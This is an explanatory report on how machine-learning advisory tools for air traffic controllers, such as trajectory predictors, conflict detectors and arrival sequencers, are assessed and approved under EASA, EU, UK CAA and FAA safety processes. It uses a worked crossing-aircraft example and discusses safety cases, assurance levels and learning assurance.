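# How machine-learning advisory tools for air traffic controllers are shown to be safe before they enter service

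## What controllers do and what the tools advise

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in good order. Controllers are licensed people who issue instructions to aircraft and are responsible for keeping them apart. They work for a service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic control in a given airspace, such as NATS in the United Kingdom or the Air Traffic Organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

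Service providers are developing advisory tools that use machine learning. These tools give a controller a prediction, an alert or a suggested action, which the controller may accept or reject. Before a tool enters live use, the provider has to show that it is safe enough. What the provider must show depends on the controller's existing job and the point in that job where the tool is used.

### Tower, approach and en route

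Tower controllers manage traffic on the runways and taxiways and in the air close to the airport, and they give permission to take off and land. Approach controllers manage the crowded airspace around one or more airports, where they guide departing aircraft as they climb away and arrange arriving aircraft into a single line for the runway. En route controllers manage the long middle part of the flight, mostly at high altitude.

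Providers divide en route airspace into sectors, which are blocks of sky with boundaries at the sides, top and bottom. Each sector has its own radio frequency and its own controller or pair of controllers. Before an aircraft moves from one sector to the next, the controllers of the two sectors agree where and at what level it will cross. They call this coordination. Within a sector, the controller issues clearances, which are instructions to climb to a level, turn onto a heading or keep to a speed. The pilot reads each one back so that the controller can catch a mishearing.

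The separation minimum is the smallest permitted distance between aircraft. In much en route airspace it is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. One aircraft may fly directly above another if they are 1,000 feet apart, because a loss of separation happens only when both distances are too small. Near the runway, the minimum also depends on wake turbulence, the rough air that an aircraft leaves behind it, so a light aircraft has to stay further behind a heavy aircraft than behind another light one.

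Good controllers do more than keep aircraft at least the minimum distance apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainees at NATS's college learn to leave traffic in a state where aircraft will stay at least that far apart even if the trainees give no further instructions.

### One crossing pair

Carvell and colleagues illustrate the judgement with two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666, whose paths cross. Some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. AEU666 is cruising at flight level 350, roughly 35,000 feet. BAW123 enters the sector at flight level 300, and the controller has agreed to hand it on at 380, so it has to climb through AEU666's level. The tracks cross at a right angle. BAW123 is 60 nautical miles from the crossing point and AEU666 is 64, and both have a ground speed of 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical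 miles a minute.

The controller can suspect a problem from the flight details alone, because the routes cross and the levels overlap. The controller then projects the two flights forward. If two aircraft fly at equal speeds on perpendicular tracks, the smallest horizontal distance between them is the difference between their distances to the crossing point, divided by √2. Here that is 4/√2, or about 2.8 miles, a little over eight minutes from now. The two aircraft are less than 5 miles apart for about three quarters of a minute around that moment.

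So separation depends on height. If BAW123 climbs faster than about 760 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above AEU666 before the sideways gap gets too small. If it climbs slower than about 460 feet a minute, it will still be 1,000 feet below when the gap opens again. At any steady rate in between, the two aircraft will lose separation. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation.

The controller can keep the two aircraft apart without relying on BAW123's climb rate. One option is to clear BAW123 only to flight level 340 and let it climb the rest of the way after the tracks have crossed. This keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet apart even if the radio then fails. The controller can instead turn AEU666 to pass behind BAW123, which can then climb without levelling off. Levelling off makes BAW123 burn more fuel and may stop it reaching its agreed exit level, while the turn makes AEU666 fly farther.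 The controller then issues the chosen clearance, listens to the readback and watches both aircraft until they are safely past each other.

### Where the tools come in

Trajectory prediction, the calculation of where an aircraft will be and at what height over the next minutes, is part of the projecting step. Climb rate, the weak point in the example above, is also the subject of a worked case in the 2024 machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In that case, a deep neural network replaces the older estimate of climb and descent rates in the system that computes flight profiles for the whole European network. By a rough estimate, that system computes 300 million trajectories on a normal day of 30,000 flights.

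A conflict detection tool compares the predicted trajectories pair by pair and flags those that come too close. Any error in the trajectories carries over into its results. Its designers can widen the margin to catch more true conflicts, but the tool will then also flag more aircraft that would have passed well clear of each other.

Tools that suggest resolutions help one step later, when the controller is choosing what to do. For the crossing pair, the tool might propose stopping BAW123 at flight level 340 or giving AEU666 a heading.

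Arrival sequencing tools mainly help approach controllers. They propose a landing order, or the gaps to leave between aircraft. EASA's second air traffic case is a spacing aid for final approach. It puts two indicators on the controller's display. One marks the separation minimum that must hold when the leading aircraft reaches the runway threshold. The other marks the spacing to aim for earlier, before the leader slows and the follower starts to catch up.

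In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, often towards airspace that a departing aircraft is about to use. A tool that estimates the likelihood of a go-around while the aircraft is still on final approach gives the tower controller time to hold the departure.

Traffic managers plan flows hours ahead and, unlike controllers, do not separate aircraft. The FAA's SMART, reported in 2026 news coverage as artificial intelligence for air traffic control, is a tool for traffic managers, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). If a bad forecast leads a traffic manager to overload a sector, a controller can still keep the aircraft apart. A tool that advises controllers is riskier because it may mislead the person who provides that protection.

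### Why a learned model is harder to check

In conventional software, engineers write a requirement, such as "alert when the predicted distance is below 5 miles and the predicted height difference below 1,000 feet", and a programmer writes code to carry it out. A reviewer can trace each requirement to its lines of code and back. A learned model has no lines of code written for each requirement. To build one that predicts climb rates, developers collect records of past flights, each with its circumstances (aircraft type, height, weather) and the climb rate that followed. An algorithm runs these examples through a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, compares the output with the recorded climb rates, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds the formula predicts well, but no single number corresponds to a requirement. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific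 aviation authorities, warns that written requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves, because its behaviour also depends on the data and the learning process.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *HUCAN*, a European research project on certifying automation, that traditional certification does not fit these systems. It assumes deterministic, rule-based software that an auditor can follow step by step, whereas learned models are opaque and may not be deterministic. Opacity is the bigger problem for the tools discussed here, because EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer freezes before approval, and a frozen model ordinarily gives the same output for the same input. But nobody can tell from the model's parameters how it will respond to an untested input. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, its term for planned checks on a learned model's data,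 training and verification.

Those checks need a boundary, called the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions of airspace, traffic, weather and inputs in which a tool has been shown to work. (EASA uses the phrase for the learned component and "operational domain" for the system around it.) The boundary guides the choice of training data, and the provider later monitors live inputs against it. The final-approach spacing aid, for example, has the boundary built into its software. Its developers lacked the data to prove the learned models safe for every combination of inputs, so they tested them separately by surface wind, runway, aircraft type and airline. The tool uses the learned models only where the error rate is low enough, and otherwise uses a more cautious calculation without machine learning.

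### EASA's levels

EASA sorts applications by how much of the deciding and acting the system does. Its 2024 guidance starts at level 1, but its 2026 paper also describes a level 0.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user | Tool types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Not specified | None of the five |
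| 1A | Supports the user in gathering or analysing information | Full | Trajectory prediction, conflict detection, go-around prediction |
| 1B | Supports the user in choosing between actions | Full | Suggested resolution, arrival sequencing |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full, with override at any time | None |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | None |
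| 3A | Decides and acts, while a human can step in on an alert | Limited | None |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | None |

EASA itself placed trajectory prediction at 1A and the spacing aid at 1B. The other placements follow from how the guidance defines the levels. A system that adds a prediction to what the user sees is 1A, so a conflict flag or a go-around probability is 1A if it comes without a recommendation. A system that helps the user choose a course of action is 1B, even if it offers only one option to accept or amend. A tool that both detects conflicts and suggests resolutions is 1B, because the guidance classifies a system by its highest-level capability.

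Advisory tools, as defined here, are therefore all level 1. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next guidance for comment. The draft extends the framework to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The levels describe who decides, and EASA rates the severity of a failure separately. A tool at a low level can therefore still fail dangerously. A trajectory predictor is only level 1A, but an error of 300 feet a minute in the climb rate it predicts would be enough to bring BAW123 and AEU666 too close.

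### Three routes to harm

An advisory tool most obviously causes harm when it is wrong and the controller follows it. Suppose the tool predicts that BAW123 will climb at 1,000 feet a minute. At that rate it would be far above AEU666 when their tracks cross, so the controller clears it straight to flight level 380. But it climbs at only 700 feet a minute, and passes less than 800 feet above AEU666 with 2.8 miles between them. A missing alert can be just as harmful if the controller assumes that no alert means no conflict. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated suggestions without checking them enough, makes this kind of harm more likely.

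A controller may also ignore a correct alert because it follows a run of false ones or because they are busy with something else. This is no worse than having no tool, provided nobody has come to depend on it. If the provider counted on the alerts when it argued that the sector was safe, or let in more traffic because of them, an ignored alert leaves the sector with less protection than the provider assumed. EASA's 2026 paper describes both over-trust and under-trust, and adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

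The remaining route requires no error, only that the tool changes how the controller works. EASA's reason for putting the spacing aid at 1B is a small example. Controllers had always worked to a separation minimum, so a new way of displaying one changed little. The earlier spacing mark had no counterpart in the old way of working, and controllers had neither the habit nor the training to work it out themselves, so they have to rely on the tool. A controller who no longer projects crossing tracks every few minutes may also get slower at it, and this will show when the tool fails. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list de-skilling among the risks that an applicant should assess.

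These routes require different evidence. Comparing a tool's predictions with what aircraft did can show how often the tool is wrong, but not whether a controller would notice. It provides no evidence about the third route, for which someone has to observe controllers at work.

### What was in use by late 2026

Machine learning has advanced furthest in tools for traffic managers and planners. NATS's *The future is now* describes machine-learning models, in service since 2023, that forecast which flights will enter UK airspace and help the company match staffing to traffic. Their forecasts have an average accuracy above 95 per cent. According to a keynote by Santurbano, traffic managers at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre use machine-learning predictions hours ahead to decide when to open and close sectors, and the German provider DFS uses the same tool at Karlsruhe. The FAA had SMART running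 nationwide by November 2026, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*.

Controllers had much less. In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues described the tools in operation around the world as ones that identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths, without suggesting what to do about them. That seems right for en route control but is too strong for approach, where conventional arrival managers have long proposed landing orders. The closest thing to an en route tool that suggests resolutions was ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype meant to offer controllers conflict-free trajectories. It was not yet in operation, and Carvell and colleagues note that it uses heuristics (rules of thumb) and no modern machine learning. Santurbano's keynote also describes a future system that would send some instructions to aircraft itself, by datalink, which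 would take it out of level 1.

Most machine-learning tools for controllers were at the simulation stage. ICM UW's *Trajectory prediction in air traffic control* describes a real-time exercise in which controllers from Warsaw worked with a trajectory predictor. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) covers a tool that predicts when a traffic pattern will become hard to handle and searches for ways to ease it.

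Arrival and go-around tools were still in research. CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* reports on ORCI, a project with prototype models for Lisbon and Barcelona. Its team chose the two airports because their arrival routes differ. At Lisbon, aircraft fly along an arc until the controller turns them towards a common point, while at Barcelona the controller lengthens or shortens parallel legs. SafeOPS, a project funded by the EU and industry, used go-around prediction as its test case. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, the project aimed to find the best way to fit such predictions into the operators' workflow.

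## How a change to air traffic control is approved

When an air traffic service provider introduces a new tool, regulators assess the whole change, including procedures and training, because they want to know how the service will be affected once controllers use the tool. Accurate predictions in tests are therefore not enough to show that it is ready for a control room. European law calls the combination of equipment, procedures and people a functional system. A new advisory tool changes the functional system, as does a new radar display or a redrawn sector boundary, and all of these changes go through much the same process.

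The process is part of the provider's safety management system, the procedures an aviation organisation uses to find hazards, assess and reduce risk, and monitor the results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, expects every member state to require its providers to have one. For a change of any size, the main product is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

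### From a proposed tool to a safety requirement

Suppose a provider wants to introduce a tool that suggests resolutions in the sectors where BAW123 and AEU666 cross. The provider's safety team first has to describe the change, including which sectors and controllers will use the tool, what data it takes in, what it displays, what the controller may do with a suggestion, and how the sector will run when the tool is switched off. If the team writes only that the tool "assists with conflict resolution", nobody can later decide whether the evidence covers a day of thunderstorms, when pilots refuse headings. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for.

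Controllers, engineers and safety specialists then go through the description looking for hazards. The tool might turn AEU666 behind BAW123 and into the path of a third aircraft. It might work from an old clearance because the controller gave BAW123 a new level by radio and has not yet entered it. It might stop during a busy period, when the controller has taken on more traffic than they could handle unaided.

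For each hazard, the team rates how bad the effect could be and how often it could happen. Severity scales usually run from no effect on safety up to a collision. An older Eurocontrol requirement, ESARR 4, also set a limit for the most severe effects. Air traffic management was to contribute directly to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. This limit covered the entire system, so one hazard in one tool could account for only a small fraction of it. The current European regulation sets no such limit and leaves providers to choose and justify their own criteria.

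The provider uses the ratings to set safety requirements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool makes 50,000 suggestions a year and the provider has decided that unsafe suggestions may cause at most one loss of separation in ten years. Suppose also that controllers accept one in five unsafe suggestions without noticing, and that the controller's later scan or a separate alert catches nine in ten of those errors in time. One unsafe suggestion in 50 would then lead to a loss of separation. The limit of 0.1 losses a year would therefore allow five unsafe suggestions a year, or one in every 10,000 suggestions.

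The requirement on the software thus depends on how often controllers accept unsafe suggestions. If they accept half of them, the tool must make no more than two a year, or one in every 25,000 suggestions. A stricter limit also requires more testing. The provider needs about 30,000 independent test cases without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, and about 75,000 to show that it is below one in 25,000.

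The multiplication also understates the risk, because it treats the controller's error and the tool's error as unrelated. An unusually slow climb or a crowded sector makes both more likely at the same time. The team should therefore measure how often controllers catch errors in the situations where the tool tends to make them, rather than rely on an average over easy traffic.

If the team seems unlikely to meet the requirement, it can redesign the change. It could add a conventional program that recalculates the separation for every suggestion, using cautious climb rates, and hides any suggestion that leaves too little separation. Engineers can check that program line by line, so the team can use it to support part of the safety argument that the learned model cannot support.

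### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of content. A claim is a statement that somebody could dispute, the evidence is what the provider found out, and the argument explains why that evidence is a reason to believe the claim. For the resolution tool, a much simplified safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sectors are at least as safe with the tool as without it | The team has looked for hazards systematically, and each one meets its criterion | Hazard log, plus everything below |
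| The tool rarely suggests an unsafe clearance | The error rate is below one in 10,000 on traffic like the traffic it will meet | Tests on recorded and simulated traffic |
| Controllers catch most unsafe suggestions | Working controllers accepted no more than one in five when the trial team planted errors | Trials with working controllers |
| Controllers can cope if the tool stops | They kept aircraft apart after the trial team removed it without warning | Trials, workload measurements, training records |
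| The tool makes suggestions only under the conditions for which the provider has evidence | Software checks the inputs against the operational design domain and withholds suggestions outside it | Tests at and beyond the boundary |
| The sectors will stay safe | The provider would notice a rise in errors early enough to act | Shadow mode, staged release, live monitoring |

A safety case has to explain why its evidence supports its claim, and this explanation is the easiest part to neglect. A million error-free predictions on last summer's flights are good evidence of how the tool performs on those flights. They support the claim about the tool only if next year's traffic is similar, and the safety case has to give a separate reason for expecting that. A new airline, a redesigned route or a change in how crews fly their climbs could each undermine that reason, even though the test results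 would stay the same.

A safety case can miss serious dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Anyone writing a case for a tool their employer has already paid for may be tempted to assume the same. An independent reviewer helps, as does a search for evidence against each claim. A safety case still has an advantage over a checklist, because it sets out its assumptions where a critic can challenge them. Project Bluebird, the British research programme behind the trial by Carvell and colleagues, also has an assurance case.

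### How much checking the software needs

Engineers use assurance levels to set how rigorously each piece of control-room software must be developed and checked. Europe's ground systems commonly use four software assurance levels (SWALs), from SWAL 1, the strictest, to SWAL 4. Another widely used standard for ground systems, published as ED-109A in Europe and DO-278A in the United States, has six levels. Aircraft software has five design assurance levels, which the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches to five classes of hazard, from catastrophic to no safety effect.

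An assurance level determines how much evidence the developers must produce: how detailed the requirements must be, how thorough the tests must be, and how independent the people checking them must be. It is not a failure rate, so nobody can deduce from "SWAL 3" that a program will fail once in so many hours.

The team sets a SWAL from the severity of the worst effect that a software failure could contribute to and the likelihood that the failure would lead to that effect. This likelihood depends heavily on the controller. If a controller reliably rejects bad suggestions, a software failure seldom leads to a loss of separation, so a lower SWAL is enough. A provider that overestimates how reliably its controllers do this will therefore underestimate the risk and check the software too little.

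EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its output without full and independent verification, but may not need it if someone verifies the output that way. It is not clear that a controller's check counts as full and independent verification when the controller is handling twenty aircraft and has a few seconds to accept a heading.

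### Who accepts the argument in Europe

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs changes to functional systems. A provider planning a change must notify its competent authority, usually the national aviation authority. The provider must also inform the other providers and, where feasible, the airlines and airports that the change affects.

The authority then decides whether to review the safety argument. It must do so if, taken together, the severity of the possible consequences and the likelihood that the argument will be complex or unfamiliar to the provider are high. A country's first machine-learning resolution tool would very probably rate high on both. If the authority reviews the argument, the provider cannot put the change into service until the authority approves it. If the authority decides against a review, the provider completes its own assessment, using change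 procedures the authority has already approved, and puts the change into service. Regulators have therefore not read the safety cases for many of the changes in daily use.

The evidence a provider must give depends on which services it provides. A provider of air traffic services, which employs the controllers, carries out a safety assessment. This covers the hazards, the criteria for judging them, the analysis and reduction of risk, and what the provider will monitor afterwards. It also covers the transition and any planned degraded modes, such as working with the tool off. The service must usually be as safe after the change as it was before, but the regulation allows a provider to argue that later improvements will make up for a temporary reduction in safety, or that a permanent reduction has other benefits.

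Providers of other services, such as radar data or weather information, carry out a safety support assessment to show that their service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in a stated context. For example, a radar data provider can show that aircraft positions arrive within a given delay and error, but not that this is good enough for the resolution tool, because it does not control how the tool or the controller uses the data. The air traffic service provider has to determine that in its own assessment.

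Equipment has had its own rules since 2023. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 divides ground equipment into three groups. EASA certifies the most critical group. Approved design organisations declare that equipment in the second group complies. The third group needs only a statement of compliance, which the service provider can issue itself. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the organisations that design and make the equipment. Equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions needs a certificate, so a resolution tool built into the control system would probably need one. A certificate does not replace the provider's safety assessment, because the same tool could work well in one sector and badly in another where procedures or traffic differ.

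Both layers are being revised. EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) describes new guidance for the equipment framework that does not change the rules themselves. (An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft that EASA publishes for public comment.) EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) covers the technical specifications for certifying, declaring or attesting equipment. The requirements for providers will take longer to revise. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) says the agency has dropped a 2019 proposal on safety assessments and safety support assessments because the equipment rules made it outdated. The agency plans to consult on simpler requirements in 2027 and finish them in 2028, so a provider that starts work on a learned tool now may have to finish the safety case under different rules.

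### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law when it left the EU, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is the competent authority. NATS therefore notifies the CAA of a change and prepares a safety assessment, much as EU providers do for their own authorities. The CAA has long published guidance on hazard identification and safety cases, and British practice relies heavily on the claim-and-evidence format. The EU's 2023 equipment rules and its AI Act came too late to be kept in UK law. EASA's guidance on machine learning has no legal force in the UK either, though a British provider may find it useful and the CAA may accept arguments based on it.

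In the United States, the FAA is both regulator and service provider. Its Air Traffic Organization (ATO) has a manual that sets out five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess the risk and treat the risk. A panel of people who know the operation carries out these steps. It rates each hazard's risk as low, medium or high by placing the hazard on a matrix of five severities, from minimal to catastrophic, and five likelihoods, from frequent to extremely improbable. A hazard that could have a catastrophic effect is rated high risk even if its likelihood is extremely remote, the second-lowest level. The ATO may not put a change into service while any of the change's risks is high.

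The managers whose units will use the change then sign to accept the remaining risk. How senior they must be depends on the level of risk and how much of the country the change affects. The FAA's Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which regulates the ATO from outside it, must approve changes to separation minima and the measures the ATO relies on to reduce an initially high risk. Most other changes don't need its approval, so an advisory tool can enter service with only the ATO's approval if the panel rates every hazard as medium or low from the start.

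The panel's first rating therefore matters a great deal, but it is unusually hard to make for a machine-learning tool because nobody has years of incident reports to draw on. The safety review of SMART was publicly disputed in 2026.

The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems used in flight, so it does not fill this gap. It explicitly excludes AI used to make airspace more efficient, and only briefly mentions air traffic management as an area where AI might improve safety. For the agency's many other uses of AI, including those it has as a service provider, the roadmap refers to a separate strategy that the FAA was still developing. An American conflict-resolution tool therefore goes through the ATO's general process, with no additional requirements from the roadmap.

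Some of the roadmap's reasoning still applies on the ground. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a learned model before use and reassess it with each update. For a learning model, they would have to assess the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a research topic. The roadmap also describes a problem for hazard analysis, in which engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects. With a neural network, they may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour in advance. The roadmap proposes extensive stress testing, with further tests of the system and the aircraft around the model.

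### What a learned model adds

EASA has gone further than the FAA on ground systems, mostly in guidance. Its main document is Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, the machine-learning guidance of March 2024. The paper groups the additional work under four headings: an analysis of the application and its risks, AI assurance, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. The fourth covers extra protection, such as the conventional separation check described above, which can compensate for any doubt the other three leave about how the model behaves.

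Learning assurance is the part with no real equivalent in older software standards. The developers first write requirements for the data as well as for the system. For a climb-rate model, they would specify the aircraft types, levels and weather that the records must cover. They collect the records, check them and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. After training the model, they test it on flights that were not used in training. They then convert it into the version that will run on the operational computers and test it again, because the conversion can alter its outputs. Finally, they check that the data and the learning process met the original requirements.

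These steps are meant to show that a model generalises and is robust. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data from its operational design domain as it did on the data used to build it. It is robust if small disturbances or unusual inputs do not make it behave badly. Both properties are hard to demonstrate, and EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods and for ways to tell whether a data set is complete and representative.

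A resolution tool at AI level 1B has to meet more human-factors objectives than a tool that only predicts, at level 1A. A stricter assurance level (SWAL) also brings more objectives and closer checking. In the Concept Paper, EASA expects for now to limit approval where a learned component would need SWAL 1 or 2. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its draft specifications likewise limit the criticality of AI systems initially and rule out learning during operation.

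This ceiling may affect the design of advisory tools more than any individual objective does. If a bad suggestion could lead directly to a collision, the model behind it would need one of the strict levels and could not be approved under this approach. The provider therefore needs either an independent check on the model's suggestions or a controller who can be relied on to catch the bad ones. A tool that relies on the controller is eligible only if controllers do catch such errors.

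### Which of these documents bind a provider

EASA describes the Concept Paper's objectives as usable but neither definitive nor detailed, and does not promise that an applicant who follows them will be approved. It can still refer to the material in an individual project, so the guidance may matter a good deal to a particular applicant even though it is not generally binding. Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, has the same status. EASA took comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, level 3 and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

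EASA began moving towards rules with NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. It proposes detailed specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI across aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems. EASA plans to issue the final specifications in 2027.

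General specifications have little effect by themselves, because the existing air traffic rules don't yet require providers to use them. EASA has promised a second NPA to link the specifications to those rules. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list Regulation 2017/373, both equipment regulations and the controller licensing rules among those it intends to amend. EASA's plan scheduled this consultation for the first quarter of 2026 and a Commission regulation for 2027, but the schedule has slipped. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the second proposal was still to come and that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first.

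EASA is writing these rules partly because of the EU's AI Act, which sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements affect air traffic control indirectly, through the people who write aviation rules. Article 108 of the Act places no duties on air traffic service providers themselves. It amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts rules about AI systems that are safety components, including rules for these providers and their equipment.

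artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* gives 27 July 2026 as the date from which it applies. That follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal three days earlier. The Omnibus adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. It also leaves approval and enforcement with the existing aviation bodies, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

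The Omnibus also postponed the Act's general duties on high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the remaining high-risk deadlines in 2028. EASA's timetable matters more to a provider planning an advisory tool, because the requirements will come through aviation rules.

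It is less clear which advisory tools are safety components. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* summarises the new definition, which covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure could endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for functions such as user assistance or service efficiency. A conflict alert easily meets this definition. On that reading, an arrival sequencer does too, even though a supplier might describe it as an efficiency tool, because a sequence with gaps that are too small could put a light aircraft in a heavy one's wake. The exclusion for user assistance is likewise unlikely to exempt any tool that a controller uses to separate aircraft.

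EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, also have a joint group drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that sets out a process for developing and approving machine-learning products. EASA intends to draw on the group's work when it completes its own means of compliance. Until the standard is finished, developers have no agreed industry process to cite and must justify their methods case by case.

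| Document | State in late 2026 | Binding on a service provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | In force, with simpler assessment rules planned for 2028 | Yes, in the EU; the UK has its own version |
| Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | In force, with guidance and specifications under revision | Yes, in the EU, along with equipment makers |
| FAA Air Traffic Organization's safety manual | In use | Yes, within the ATO |
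| AI Act, Article 108 | Applies from 27 July 2026 | No, it binds those who write aviation rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | No |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, final text due in 2027 | No |
| Second AI proposal from EASA | Still awaited in September 2026 | No |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | In drafting | No |
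| FAA AI roadmap | Published 2024 | No, and it does not cover ground tools |

A European provider that introduced a machine-learning advisory tool at the end of 2026 would be legally bound by the general rules for changes and equipment, but by no rules specific to machine learning. The general rules still require a complete and valid argument, which would be hard to write for a neural network without doing most of what the Concept Paper describes.

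### Objections from pilots and controllers

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, set out its objections to NPA 2025-07 in Halldale. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers, and it warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It also wants AI in air traffic control certified to the same standards as any other system. It considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, unsuitable for safety-critical use.

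EASA's statements in the same article address each of the ECA's points only indirectly. The agency says it classifies systems by how much authority they have and asks for stronger oversight of the most critical ones. It also says the new framework builds on the existing principles of human oversight and development assurance. Advisory tools leave the decision with the controller, so the dispute about authority is fairly small for them. The ECA's concern applies more strongly to level 2 systems, but those may be some way off. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says in the article that EASA expects no level 2 approvals before 2035.

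The ECA and EASA disagree more fundamentally about black boxes. Read strictly, the ECA's condition would exclude deep neural networks. EASA is prepared to accept such a model if the developers can account for its data, test its behaviour and give users an explanation they can work with. Such an explanation could be that the tool predicts a slow climb because the aircraft is heavy and the air is warm. This helps a controller judge the suggestion, but it does not let an investigator trace the calculation. The ECA asks for both a usable explanation and a traceable calculation. EASA is in effect assuming that good evidence about a model's behaviour can substitute for an understanding of its mechanism.

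The ECA also fears that a system might keep giving made-up answers when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, without warning the user. EASA lists behaviour on data from outside the intended domain among the problems its proposal addresses, and would require monitoring in service. A provider can test for this problem by giving the tool inputs from outside the domain and checking whether the suggestions stop.

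Controllers' organisations have tended to concentrate on responsibility. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has long held that the controller should remain the key element of the system, and that the law should be clear about a controller's responsibilities when working with automation. An investigator will question a controller who rejects the tool's suggestion and chooses a heading that goes wrong, but also one who accepts a bad suggestion without checking it. EASA encourages authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, but this does not settle who is liable. Controllers who expect blame for every rejection will probably reject fewer suggestions.

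Unease about AI goes beyond the unions. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that 66.7 per cent of respondents to an EASA ethics survey rejected at least one of the AI scenarios put to them. The figure is weak evidence of opinion on advisory tools, because respondents were counted if they rejected even one scenario. Respondents' concerns included the limits of AI performance and accountability, and they wanted EASA and the national authorities to regulate AI firmly.

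## Tests on recorded traffic

A developer can test a prediction tool on recorded traffic, without involving any aircraft. The model receives the data available at a past moment and makes a prediction, which the developer compares with what the aircraft then did. A computer can repeat this for millions of flights, including ones from stormy days that no trial could arrange. The method works best when the recording contains the right answer, as it does for a climb rate, and much less well for a proposed heading, because the aircraft may never have flown it.

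### Learning assurance in order

Developers set requirements for the data before anyone trains a model. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, they specify how accurate and detailed the records must be, where they come from, how people or programs label them, and what protects them from corruption. They also have to say how confident they are that the records still apply to the period in which the tool will run. Climb records from before an airline changed its climb speeds could be accurate but out of date.

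The data must also be complete and representative. A data set is complete if it has enough examples from every part of the operational design domain. Developers can check this by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the records in each. For example, 100 aircraft types, 40 height bands and 10 temperature ranges make 40,000 boxes. Adding 10 wind ranges makes 400,000, so even a very large archive will leave some empty. A data set is representative if its records occur in the same proportions as in real traffic. An archive with equal numbers of records for every aircraft type might be complete, but it would not be representative. EASA reports from the MLEAP project that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

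The developers then divide the records into a training set for adjusting the model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set reserved for measuring the result. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. This rule is weak for radar data because it allows two points ten seconds apart in the same climb to go into different sets, even though training on one is almost the same as training on the other. Developers can avoid this by keeping all of a flight's points in the same set. Reserving the most recent months for the test set is better still, because it also tests the model on later traffic than it was trained on.

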